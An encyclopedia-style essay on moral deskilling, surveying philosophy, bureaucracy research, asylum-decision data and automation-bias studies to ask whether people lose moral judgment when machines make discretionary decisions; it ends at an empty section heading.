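# Moral deskilling: whether people lose moral judgment when machines make discretionary decisions

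## Discretion, exceptional cases and the argument that delegation erodes judgment

Moral deskilling is the loss of moral skill through lack of practice, or the failure to acquire it. Moral skill here means a practised ability to notice what matters morally in a situation and judge how to respond. Philosophers took the idea from the sociology of work, where "deskilling" describes what happens to a trade when machines and managers take over the parts that used to need a trained worker. Officials, soldiers and professionals may be deskilled in a similar way when automated systems take over decisions that once required their judgment. The concern is greatest for people with discretion, the authority to decide a case on its merits where rules leave room for judgment or fit the case badly.

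In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes a morning when he and his fellow soldiers held that kind of authority. In spring 2004 he was a US Army Ranger on a sniper team, watching for Taliban fighters from a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. The cover was poor and a farmer soon spotted them. A girl of about five or six then came up from the village with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around the team, pretending unconvincingly to herd the animals while she glanced at the soldiers. They heard chirping and thought she was whistling to the goats, but later realised it came from a radio. After she left, Taliban fighters arrived, and following a gunfight the team had to call for evacuation.

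Back at the safe house they talked over what they would do if it happened again. Scharre reads the laws of war as allowing them to have shot her. Those laws set no minimum age for combatants. Anyone who takes part in hostilities becomes one, and reporting a unit's position to the enemy counts as taking part. Nobody suggested shooting her. Scharre recalled in *Army of None* (2018), a talk published by the Carnegie Council, that they discussed catching whoever came up the mountain, patting them down for a radio, and working out how long they had before word got back to the village.

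The girl is an exceptional case, meaning one where applying the rule as written would defeat its purpose or do serious wrong. A rule that identifies targets by their behaviour works tolerably for adults who have chosen to fight, but it also makes a target of a small child whom adults have sent up a hill with a radio.

The law permits soldiers to attack a combatant but does not oblige them to, so the team broke no rule by leaving her alone. The harm comes when someone turns that permission into an instruction. In the book, Scharre imagines a machine programmed to kill lawful enemy combatants, and it attacks her. In his Carnegie Council talk, he predicted more loosely that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed her. That doesn't follow, because a machine could also comply by holding its fire. But someone would have had to foresee her case and program the machine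 to hold fire, and *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* (Stanford News, 2019) quotes him asking how anyone would even begin to write such rules in advance.

This is one soldier's memory of one mission, which he calls a relatively simple case, so it cannot show how often soldiers judge such situations correctly. Scharre sets it beside the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 had to decide whether five American missiles on his warning screen were real. Petrov reasoned that a genuine first strike would be far larger, checked with the ground radar operators, who saw nothing, and correctly reported a malfunction. Sunlight on cloud tops had caused the false alarm. Petrov had to judge whether the machine's information was true, but on the mountain shooting would have been wrong even if a machine had every fact right, including the radio. Moral deskilling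 is a claim about this second kind of judgment, about what is right to do given the facts, while most of what researchers have measured about automation and skill concerns the first.

### Equity, and the people who exercise it

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle explains why such cases keep arising. He argues that all law is universal, but that on some matters no universal statement is always correct. The legislator therefore writes down what holds for the most part, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. The fault lies in the subject matter, not in the law or the legislator. When the general wording fails a particular case, it is right to supply "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". Aristotle calls this correction equity and compares it to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

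Equity in this sense is a form of justice, and the person who exercises it is still pursuing the lawmaker's aim. Aristotle also calls it a state of character. A second rulebook listing the exceptions could not replace equity for long, because it too would consist of general statements.

Scholars disagree about whom Aristotle meant to trust with equity. On the usual reading, judges may depart from a rule when following it would be unjust. Beever (2004) rejects this reading in *Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice*, partly because Aristotle elsewhere says that judges follow the law and arbitrators apply equity, and partly because he warned against changing laws lightly. On either reading, someone has to recognize when following the rule would be unjust.

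In a modern state, the person who exercises discretion is often a fairly junior employee. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and others who deal with the public directly and have wide discretion over what people get. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, write that although an agency may formally issue the decision, in practice the welfare worker or tax inspector decides whether to grant the benefit or how large the fine will be. Lipsky argued that these decisions, together with the routines and shortcuts that workers invent to get through the day, effectively become the policy.

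More rules do not necessarily shrink this discretion. Lipsky observed that welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could enforce them only selectively, and that police officers could not arrest someone for every infraction they saw. Some situations are too complicated for a set procedure. Others call for a response to the individual, because the public wants agencies to show compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality, and these aims conflict. Zacka (2018) gives an example of the resulting dilemma, in which a worker must decide whether to go out of their way for a particularly disadvantaged client or offer only what they could realistically offer everyone.

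Lipsky did not idealise discretion, and one of his cases concerns hospitals run by the US Veterans Administration. These hospitals could not treat outpatients, except to provide care such as blood tests before an expected admission. Doctors seem to have stretched that exception to cover patients who needed treatment but no bed. When the agency began to allow outpatient care openly, the pre-admission list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved directly to the new programme.

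The other case comes from Boston, where in December 1968 the housing authority adopted a rule meant to racially integrate its projects. Staff had to offer each applicant places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Many of them disliked the rule and got round it, mainly to help the elderly, poor whites they had always favoured. They coached preferred applicants on how to qualify as emergencies, and files for other people went missing. Managers also failed to report vacancies.

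The doctors and the housing staff used much the same power to read an exception generously. So discretion, which an employer or a law confers, is different from moral skill, which a person may lack, or may have without using it well. Lipsky also met workers who denied having discretion, telling clients "It's the law" when they could have made an exception, partly to spare themselves the strain of deciding.

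### Three degrees of delegation

Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to machines. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) describe "system-level bureaucracies", organisations that once employed large numbers of street-level bureaucrats but have since moved away from human judgment of each individual case. Many arrangements lie between these two, so anyone arguing about what delegation does to people has to specify how much those people have delegated.

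In some cases, the machine only advises. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) discusses an algorithm from the US military academy at West Point that ranks members of a terrorist network by their value as targets, and tends to place mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. An officer can still choose a different target, or none.

A further step is to let the machine decide, subject to a human veto. By Scharre's count, more than thirty countries had defensive weapons of this sort by 2018, for use when missiles and rockets arrive too fast for people to respond to each one. The weapon picks its targets and fires while a crew watches, ready to stop it. A reviewer is a person who approves, corrects or vetoes a machine's decisions instead of making them. Vallor imagines a reviewer with a more civilian-looking job, who sits in front of a cyber-defence system and approves or rejects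 each counterattack it proposes.

In the most extreme form of delegation, the machine decides alone. The Israeli Harpy drone can circle over a wide area for up to two and a half hours, find an enemy radar and destroy it without human approval. The people who launch it need not know that a radar is there. Automated fines and benefit awards are delegated to the same degree when no official reviews the case before the decision is issued.

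ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an advocacy group, lists the Harpy with the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defence systems as weapons that have for decades been able to engage targets without a human pulling the trigger on each shot. The defence systems still count as supervised weapons as long as a crew can intervene. In practice, though, these categories can blur. A system meant only to advise can in effect make the decision if its users show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgment. A veto is also mostly nominal when the reviewer has only a fraction of a second to object, which Vallor reports was already the case with several weapons in 2013.

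### From factory work to moral judgment

Sociologists usually trace the idea of deskilling to Harry Braverman's Marxist study *Labor and Monopoly Capital: The Degradation of Work in the Twentieth Century* (1974). Braverman argued that as work came to look cleaner and more automated, it required less skill and workers lost control over it. Besides machinery, he gave a central place to Frederick Taylor, the founder of "scientific management", who insisted that managers dictate how workers carry out each task. The book started a heated argument known as "Bravermania", according to the abstract of *Continuity and Change in Labor Process Analysis*, and Anderson, Ling and Brophy, in *Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital Fifty Years On*, still count deskilling among the ideas that sustain the field.

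Shannon Vallor, a philosopher who works on technology and virtue, applied the idea of deskilling to ethics. Her 2013 paper starts from Braverman's machinists, whose skills lost value as factories bought automated machine tools. She notes that academics had since used the concept less, largely because computers seemed to create as many skilled jobs as they destroyed. She cites a 2006 conference paper by Noemi Manders-Huits that had already discussed moral deskilling, but most people now credit the idea to Vallor. In *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, Green credits it to a 2015 article of hers and defines it as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice.

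When factory machinists lose a skill, the obvious harm is to their wages and bargaining power. Vallor is concerned with a different harm. People regret the disappearance of handicraft even when factory goods are as good, because they value the human ability to make beautiful and useful objects. She holds that moral skills have far more of this kind of value.

Her paper is philosophical and does not measure anyone's moral judgment. She says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question that depends on how they use it. She also allows for moral upskilling, in which technology improves moral skill, for instance by drawing a soldier's attention to morally important features of a battlefield. And she concedes that an army could produce much the same loss without computers, by training its officers to follow decision trees and legal templates, a method similar to Taylor's.

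### The argument in six premises

Vallor supplies most of the materials for a general argument that delegation erodes moral judgment. It has six premises.

1. Recognising exceptional cases is a skill. Some people are better at it than others, and those who are good at it often see what a situation calls for without working through a formula, as the sniper team did.

2. The skill decays, or never forms, without practice. Vallor follows Aristotle here: people become honest by telling the truth over and over, at first with an honest person to guide them. The premise covers experienced people who get rusty. It also covers newcomers who never build the skill because a machine does the work that used to teach it, which is failure to acquire.

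3. Delegation removes the practice. Once a machine settles the cases, people meet fewer situations in which anything depends on their own judgment. How many fewer will vary with the degree of delegation and with which cases the machine takes.

4. Reviewing a machine's decisions does not replace that practice. Vallor thinks that supervising and vetoing draw on a much narrower set of skills than deciding does. She adds that a person fit to overrule a decision must first have made many decisions of the same or a similar kind.

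5. Ordinary moral life does not replace it either. Soldiers and caseworkers go on raising children and falling out with their neighbours, whatever software their employer buys. If the judgment they form there carries over to their work, automation takes little from them. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, brought this premise into the open by arguing that Vallor's case depends on it.

6. The loss is bad even if the machine decides well. Vallor grants, for the sake of argument, that robots might one day judge the use of force with fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers. She maintains that a world in which soldiers no longer had the skill would still be worse for it.

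Premises 1 to 5 together imply that people who hand over enough discretionary decisions will become worse at spotting cases where the rule should not apply. If premise 4 is false, an employer may be able to preserve this skill by keeping people on as reviewers, whereas if premise 5 is false, the skill has a source that no employer controls. Premise 6 is a value judgment that only some critics of automation need. Critics who expect machines to keep mishandling exceptional cases already have a reason to want people who can catch the mistakes. The argument has to rest on the worth of the skill itself only if machines handle those cases well.

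## Whether recognising exceptions is a skill

Machines can erode people's ability to recognise exceptional cases only if that ability comes from practice, and it may not. Any decent adult may already be able to see when a rule gives the wrong result, so that years of deciding cases add little. Alternatively, practice may not make anyone reliably good at it, because people never find out whether their decisions were right.

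### Know-how and virtue

Vallor thinks of moral skill as practised know-how, which is only one part of being a good person. An honest person, for example, has to want to tell the truth, but also has to learn whom to tell, when, how and how much. Someone who sincerely wants to do right but lacks this know-how will keep getting it wrong.

Vallor concludes that moral skill is necessary for virtue but not sufficient. She relies on a passage in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1105a30-35) where Aristotle gives three conditions for acting virtuously. The person must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. Someone with moral skill can fall short of this by using the skill unreliably or by behaving well for non-moral reasons.

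Julia Annas, in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), compares virtue to practical skills such as playing the piano. She argues that a skill differs from a routine because the learner tries to understand what they are doing, keeps trying to do it better, and becomes able to explain it. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, list her among the theorists who equate moral skill with virtue, while they list Vallor as someone who sees skill as scaffolding for virtue.

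Hovd objects that Aristotle's three conditions for a virtuous act do not establish that a virtuous person has a separate layer of skills on which the virtues are built. Aristotle distinguished virtues from crafts, though he thought people acquire both by habituation. One of his reasons, in Book 6 of the *Ethics*, is that a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better at the craft than one who makes it by accident, whereas a person who does wrong on purpose is worse than one who does it unwittingly.

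Hovd is right that this dispute doesn't damage the deskilling argument, which requires only that people acquire the ability by exercising it. In Aristotle's account, that is as true of virtues as of crafts. But the dispute does affect what people stand to lose. If Vallor is right, officials could lose their know-how and keep their good intentions, whereas on Annas's view an official who no longer sees what a case calls for has lost part of their good character.

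Moral skill is not only an Aristotelian idea. Schuster, in *A Deontological Model of Moral Skill*, argues that duty-based ethics would also benefit from a skill-like conception of virtue. He has to deal with the apparent difficulty that skilful people sometimes break rules, though for anyone interested in equity this is more of an attraction.

### From following rules to seeing what matters

The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer at Berkeley, applied their well-known account of how people acquire skills to ethics in *What Is Morality?* (1990). They describe five stages, using driving and chess as examples. A novice follows rules that require no feel for the situation, such as changing gear at a fixed speed. An advanced beginner has met enough real cases to use cues that the rules leave out, such as the sound of the engine. A competent performer has too many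 cues to attend to, so they pick a plan and begin to feel responsible for how it turns out. A proficient performer sees at once what matters but still has to work out what to do about it, while an expert immediately sees both.

Caseworkers in a benefits office might progress in the same way. A new caseworker stops the payments of anyone who misses an interview, because that is the rule. An experienced one glances at the file, sees that the claimant was in hospital that week, and continues the payments.

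The Dreyfus brothers thought that experts usually act without deliberating and often can't say why they did what they did. Annas expects experts to be able to give their reasons, and most government offices require a written reason for an exception. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. Researchers then questioned them about particular incidents and identified a set of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later project turned the cues into a training programme for new nurses. The two views are therefore easier to reconcile than they look, since experts can, given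 help, put at least some of an intuitive skill into words, and newcomers can learn part of it by instruction. But these nurses were judging a medical fact, and they could later check their judgment against a blood test.

Schuster and Lazar argue that paying attention to the right things is a skill, and it is plainly a moral one. On their account, a skill has conditions of success, people develop it through practice guided by those conditions, and the tools they use shape it. A bicycle mechanic learns by trial and error that the chain must not rub against other parts, and a mechanic with a professional workshop develops different abilities from an amateur who restores old bikes with a hammer and punch.

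Attention fits the pattern reasonably well. A small child stares at someone in a wheelchair, whereas most adults have learned to take account of the person's needs without staring. They learned this partly from being told "don't stare" and partly from the pleased or irritated faces of the people they looked at. Tools also affect which cues people learn to notice. Friends who live far apart get good at reading each other's moods from tone of voice and how often they post, and have less use for noticing subtle physical cues. Schuster and Lazar admit that the standards for good attention vary with the relationship, the setting and the culture, but reply that standards of comfort and safety also vary between bikes. They base their argument that attention is a skill on everyday examples like these, and do not measure how well anyone attends.

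Everyday examples may also show only moral competence, which Shepherd distinguishes from moral skill in *Practical structure and moral skill*. Most adults have moral competence: in daily life they can usually tell right from wrong and usually do what is right. Moral skill would mean a high rate of success in difficult or unusual situations. Shepherd compares the difference to that between a middle-aged father playing hockey at the local rink and a Stanley Cup winner. He quotes, and disagrees with, the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought that the path of duty was plain and that an upright person could rarely mistake it.

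Scharre's story about the girl with the goats seems to show competence by this test. Most people who had never held a rifle would also have known not to shoot her. The story shows that rules can give the wrong answer, but it is weak evidence that recognising when they do takes practice. Dilemmas like Zacka's, about how much to do for one disadvantaged client, are better candidates for skill.

Shepherd accepts that people can become skilled at problems like that, but only within a particular line of work, and even there he expects them to fail fairly often. He thinks a professor who handles students and colleagues superbly would start almost from scratch on a battlefield. He believes humans can't achieve moral excellence across a whole life, because there are too many kinds of situation and too little time to practise them all. This view is compatible with the deskilling argument, which is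 about officials and soldiers losing an ability they use in their own jobs.

People may instead be able to learn moral judgment by study, in which case they could maintain it by reading. The Australian National University's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a description of a research project that Lazar directs, acknowledges this as a serious rival view. The project team expected to argue against it on the ground that judgment requires sensitivity to the morally relevant features of a situation, which people are unlikely to have without experience. Vallor says more bluntly that nobody learns to act well from ethics textbooks and legal briefs alone. Neither the team nor Vallor has tested the claim, and the nurses' training programme shows that instruction can sometimes teach what seemed to come only from experience.

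### Learning without feedback

The most serious case against moral skill comes from research on when to trust expert intuition. Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Klein spent much of his studying experts who get it right, such as fire commanders who act on the first workable option that comes to mind. They set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition develops only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person can learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

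People still have intuitions where the conditions don't hold, and those intuitions feel no different. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure. Experience can even make things worse. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected the people he had picked out.

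Officials who make exceptions get poor feedback on their decisions. Someone who refuses a claim often never hears what happened to the claimant. If the claimant doesn't come back, that may look like proof that they could manage without the money. This is close to the mistake of the doctor who spread typhoid by examining patients with unwashed hands, then took their illness as proof that he had predicted it correctly. Even knowing all the consequences would not settle whether the refusal was fair. Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker as uncertain environments in which the best moves still reliably improve the odds. Soldiers can therefore learn from results how to win a fight, but not whether they should have fired.

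Kahneman and Klein also report a review by the psychologist James Shanteau of which occupations produce real expertise. Livestock judges, test pilots and accountants did well. Court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts, whose work is more like a discretionary official's, did poorly. Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others.

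If officials have no skill at recognising exceptions, delegating decisions to machines cannot erode it and may bring considerable benefits. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared human judgment with mechanical prediction, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, humans did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein also think that formulas have made loan decisions fairer, faster and cheaper.

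But they attach conditions to using a formula, including a reliable way to measure success and a body of similar cases. Lenders have both, because borrowers either repay or default and there are many of them. Exceptional cases have neither, and without a clear right answer, officials can't learn from them. It is also hard to prove that anything else would handle these cases better than officials do.

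### How much officials disagree

If officials learn from experience, those who decide similar cases should reach increasingly similar decisions. In the US asylum system, they often haven't. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. Clerks in the asylum offices assign cases at random, so officers in the same office should see a similar mix of claims.

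In one office, individual officers' asylum grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%. One officer there decided 273 Chinese cases and granted none. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another.

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues counted officers as out of line if their grant rate was more than 50% above or below the average for their office. On claims from a group of countries that produce many successful applicants, only 2% of officers were out of line in the most consistent office, against 51% in the least consistent. The measure somewhat exaggerates this gap because it allows more variation in offices with higher grant rates. In an office that grants 62% of claims, an officer's grant rate can be anywhere from 31% to 93% without being out of line, while in one that grants 26% the range is only 13%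 to 39%. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, since two offices that both granted 26% had 18% and 51% of their officers out of line.

The problem is not limited to asylum officers in those years. In *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, Taylor treats the disparities as a repeat of what other agencies had already experienced. TRAC, a research group whose first report came out in 2006, was still finding differences between judges eleven years later in *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned*.

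Suppose that every claim has one right answer and that the two Miami judges heard equally strong cases. A judge's error rate can't be smaller than the gap between the share of claims the judge grants and the share that deserve to succeed. The two judges' error rates must therefore add up to at least 83 percentage points, so at least one of them was wrong in more than four cases out of ten. We can't tell from the figures which one, and the other may have been excellent. The figures rule out the idea that experienced judges are generally good at deciding these claims, but they are compatible with premise 1, which asserts that some judges are much better than others.

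Also, most asylum decisions depend on whether the applicant is telling the truth and whether the danger at home meets a legal definition, not on whether to make an exception. *Refugee Roulette* is good evidence that discretion can be very inconsistent. We can only infer that officials would be just as inconsistent about when to set a rule aside, although it would be surprising if they did better at that harder task.

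### Where feedback might come from

Defenders of moral skill can reply that officials learn from other people as well as from outcomes. Vallor, for example, says that learners need correction from people who already have the expertise. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues think that training, supervisory review and quality checks could well explain why officers in some offices made similar decisions.

Colleagues can probably teach each other to agree, but it is less clear whether they teach each other to judge correctly. Shepherd quotes the philosopher Daniel Jacobson, who objects that social feedback brings people into line with their peers and superiors, and that the considerations those peers and superiors accept may not be the ones that matter. For example, a clerk in the Boston housing authority who learned from colleagues would have learned to favour elderly white applicants.

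Appeals could give officers feedback from outside their own office. When an asylum officer declines to grant a claim, the applicant can present it afresh to an immigration judge, and about 65% of cases go on to court. This feedback is one-sided, because nobody sends on the claims that an officer granted by mistake. It is also noisy, because the judges' own grant rates range from 5% to 88%.

The remaining source of feedback is the people affected, who know things that colleagues and courts don't, such as what a refusal did to a family. Their reactions work well as feedback in Schuster and Lazar's wheelchair example, where the person one might offend is present and is the only one with much at stake. But in an office that hands out something scarce, an official who makes an exception for one applicant sees that person's gratitude and doesn't hear from the applicants further down the list who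 lose out.

According to Shepherd, Matt Stichter, a philosopher who defends the idea that virtues are skills, concedes that moral skill is hard to acquire. Stichter suggests aiming for competence, since feedback about plainly immoral acts is clearer than feedback about fine distinctions. Shepherd replies that if competence is the aim, there is no reason to talk of skill. That seems fair as a point about the word, but the deskilling argument only requires that practice make officials better at handling exceptions than they would otherwise have been, even if they never become experts.

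Disagreement also doesn't always reflect a lack of skill. One asylum office was very consistent on Chinese claims, with 3 of 42 officers out of line with their colleagues. On Indian claims, 15 of 39 were out of line, and officers' grant rates ranged from 3% to 88%. General carelessness or poor training is an unlikely explanation, since it should have affected the Chinese cases too. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that the officers disagreed about how much persecution there was in India, or about how many Indian applicants were committing fraud. Two officers could be equally perceptive about an applicant and still disagree on those questions.

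This defence has limits, since among immigration judges the chance of winning asylum also varied with the judge's gender and previous career. Some of that variation may reflect reasoned differences of outlook, but an applicant might understandably doubt it.

### Noticing, judging, wanting and daring

The objection about feedback applies more to some parts of making a good exception than to others. An official has to notice that something about the case matters, judge what it calls for, want to do it, and have the courage to do it.

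Noticing is the most likely of these to improve with practice. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise an anomaly as a mark of genuine expertise. Some doctors can sense that a patient's illness fits no familiar category, and then search slowly and deliberately for the true diagnosis. An official who never learns whether past exceptions were right can still learn what an ordinary case looks like by reading hundreds of files. This is an inference from medicine, and its weakness is that an exceptional case need not look unusual. If dozens of claimants miss interviews for the same good reason, an official may become so used to the reason that they stop noticing it.

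The objection applies more strongly to judging. Practice could plausibly improve judgment in an office with good supervisors, where the people affected can challenge decisions and someone checks the grants as well as the refusals. Without those conditions, ten years of deciding cases may make people more confident without improving their judgment much.

Aristotle believed that practice also shapes what people want, and in Vallor's example the learner comes to see honesty as good in itself. A heavy caseload does not obviously have the same effect. The Boston staff had plenty of practice, but it seems not to have improved their sense of fairness.

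Aristotle also said that people become brave by doing brave things, so practice may help with daring too. But whether a caseworker dares to make an exception must depend a good deal on what happened to the last colleague who made one. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* describes a view on which moral experts must consistently act well, not just judge well. By that standard, an official who sees the right answer but is afraid to give it lacks expertise. If moral skill covers only noticing and judging, the same official may have lost none of it. Lipsky's workers who denied having any discretion may still have seen that a client deserved an exception.

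## Deskilling distinguished from deference, lost authority and shifted blame

Suppose a computer proposes which benefit claims to refuse, and an officer approves or overturns each refusal. The rules bar anyone with more than £10,000 in the bank. One claimant has £14,000, so the computer proposes to refuse him. A letter in his file says the money is an insurance payout for rebuilding his kitchen after a fire, and that he has no other savings. The rule is meant to exclude people who could live on their savings. He can't, so his case is exceptional. The officer approves the refusal in under a minute.

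Working with the computer may have deskilled her, but she may also never have learned to spot such cases. Or she may have the skill and not have used it, perhaps because she trusted the computer, had no power to overrule it, had no time to open the letter, or felt that the decision was no longer hers. The man goes without support whichever explanation is right, but the remedies differ. Retraining, for example, doesn't help an officer whose software won't let her make an exception. Likewise, officials let wrong decisions through in the Australian and Dutch benefits scandals, but that doesn't by itself show that they had lost any skill.

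The way to find out is to change one thing at a time and see whether she starts catching cases like this one.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) describes in doctors. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person abandons a correct judgment because the machine gave wrong advice. The officer commits the first kind if she skips the letter because the computer flagged nothing unusual. She commits the second if she reads it, thinks the man should get his money, and then decides that the computer must be right.

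People can make both kinds of error with their skills intact. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave overdoses to six patients. Its operators disregarded troubling clinical observations because they had come to trust the machine over their own expertise. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that incorrect advice from a supposed AI system also affected participants' judgments of defendants in simulated cases.

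The test for deference is to take away the computer's proposal and give the officer similar files. If she catches the exceptional cases at once, she still had the skill, since a skill that has decayed for years should not return overnight. The remedy is to change how she uses the computer, for instance by warning her where it tends to go wrong. Teaching her to distrust it in general would be a mistake, because people can also ignore good advice. Sparrow and Hatherley mention a patient who received a 37-fold overdose of antibiotics after staff ignored several computerised warnings.

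Writers on deskilling do not always distinguish it from deference. In the literature review *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) describe a paper that warned of deskilling and cited a 2003 study in which doctors in training interpreted electrocardiograms less accurately when a computer had annotated them wrongly. This is a good example of automation bias, but it doesn't show that the doctors had become worse at reading electrocardiograms without annotations.

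### Lacking the authority or the time

The officer may have read the letter and seen that the refusal was unfair, but had no power to stop it. Her employer can test this by leaving the computer in place and telling her that she may now grant exceptions. If she grants one in this case, the rules were the cause, and the remedy is to change them.

The authority has to be real. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026, *Don't blame me*) call options that leave a person no meaningful decision "pseudo-choices". In their experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the participant's group. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could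 not get the drone out of trouble. An officer has much the same kind of choice if the only alternative to approving a computer's proposed refusal is to send the case back to the queue, where the computer will propose the same refusal again.

Lack of time needs a separate test, because if the officer has to clear a file a minute, she still can't read the letter after the computer is removed. If she starts overturning bad refusals once she has twenty minutes per file, the remedy is a smaller caseload. Time pressure may also be why she relies on the computer, in which case more time would end her deference as well.

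### Feeling that the decision belongs to someone else

An officer with enough time and authority might still notice the letter, suspect that the refusal is wrong, and let the refusal through because she thinks the computer made the decision and she only processed it. This is a form of what psychologists call moral disengagement, in which people avoid holding themselves to their own standards, for example by blaming a superior or a system.

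The professionals in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a qualitative study of how people experience AI bias, had a similar worry, that automation distances people from moral responsibility. The paper calls this automation bias, but a person with automation bias believes the machine's answer, while a person who has shifted the blame may think the answer is wrong and approve it anyway.

The drone experiment measured how responsible people felt, using a questionnaire they filled in after the tenth situation. Every available action in that situation led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one failure. Those who had only one selectable action felt less morally responsible than the rest, while people with two options felt no less responsible than people with six. It is unclear whether the participants with one option shifted responsibility on to the AI, because the paper's abstract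 reports no change in how they judged it, but the results section reports a significant change.

These participants were arguably right to feel less responsible, since they had little influence over the outcome. They also made better decisions than the others in the first nine situations, because the AI never removed the correct action. The experiment shows that taking away choice weakens people's sense of responsibility, but not that this makes them approve decisions they believe to be wrong, as the officer would be doing.

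Her employer could test for shifted blame by telling her that she will sign each decision and explain it to the claimant in person, while keeping the computer, the rules and the workload the same. If she then stops approving bad refusals, the remedy is to make that arrangement permanent.

If the officer's judgment recovers when the computer is taken away, her skill has survived. But the recovery does not show whether she had been deferring or shifting the blame, because taking the computer away removes both the advice and the thing to blame. A simple way to tell is to ask her privately, with the computer's proposal still on the screen, what she thinks the man deserves. If she has been deferring, she will say that he should be refused.

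### Losing the skill, never learning it, or learning the wrong thing

Suppose the officer now works without the computer, has plenty of time and the authority to make exceptions, and is personally responsible for the decision. If she still passes over the letter, or reads it without seeing why it matters, the most likely explanation is that she lacks the skill.

An officer who lacks the skill may have lost it through lack of practice, or she may have joined after the computer arrived and never learned it. Natali and colleagues call the failure to learn "upskilling inhibition", while others call it "never-skilling". Cottingham (2026) reports three ways one research team thinks this happens to medical students. The AI may supply the answers, so students never develop their own reasoning. They may not learn when to trust its output and when to check it, or they may become unable to monitor their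 own thinking and recognise uncertainty. The second of these would look like automation bias in practice, so an officer may defer too much because she never learned when to check the computer's output.

An unaided test alone can't distinguish a lost skill from one that never formed. Greengrass suggests looking at how quickly people improve when they return to the work. Memory researchers have found that people can relearn material they seem to have forgotten faster than they would learn it from scratch, so a doctor who has lost a diagnostic skill should regain it sooner than one who never had it would learn it. This prediction about medicine still needs testing, and applying it to moral judgment takes a further inference. The distinction matters for the remedy because an officer who is merely rusty might need a short refresher, while a newcomer might need years of supervised cases.

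The computer may also have taught her something false. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a picture of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones. A fake AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 pictures but was always wrong about one kind. On the ten pictures of that kind, people with the AI made 2.2 mistakes on average, compared with 0.7 for people without it. In a second experiment, with 199 participants, the volunteers then continued alone, and those who had worked with the AI kept making its mistakes.

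This complicates the test for deference, because someone who was merely deferring should recover as soon as the machine is removed. These participants did not, even though people could do the task well unaided and 60 pictures had hardly given them time to lose a skill. In later experiments, described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute found that warnings made people less likely to adopt the AI's errors, but warned participants with AI support still made more mistakes than people who had worked without it.

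Counting cells is not a moral judgment, but an officer could plausibly learn in the same way to assume that any balance over £10,000 means a claimant doesn't need help. Her mistakes would reveal this because they would match the computer's. She would need someone to go through the cases the computer got wrong, and more practice alongside the same computer could make her worse.

### How deference can turn into deskilling

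Natali and colleagues found that some papers treat over-reliance as the cause of deskilling and others treat it as a consequence. Both can be true, because an officer who relies on the computer gets less practice, and once her judgment has declined she has a good reason to rely on it more. An officer who passes an unaided test still has the skill, but she could be losing it.

Natali and colleagues build over-reliance into their definition of moral deskilling, but an officer may also lose the skill without relying on the computer too much, or at all, if it settles most cases before they reach her. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint that, in medical education, terms such as "over-reliance" and "misuse" collapse different psychological mechanisms into a single pattern of behaviour.

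### Who can lose a skill

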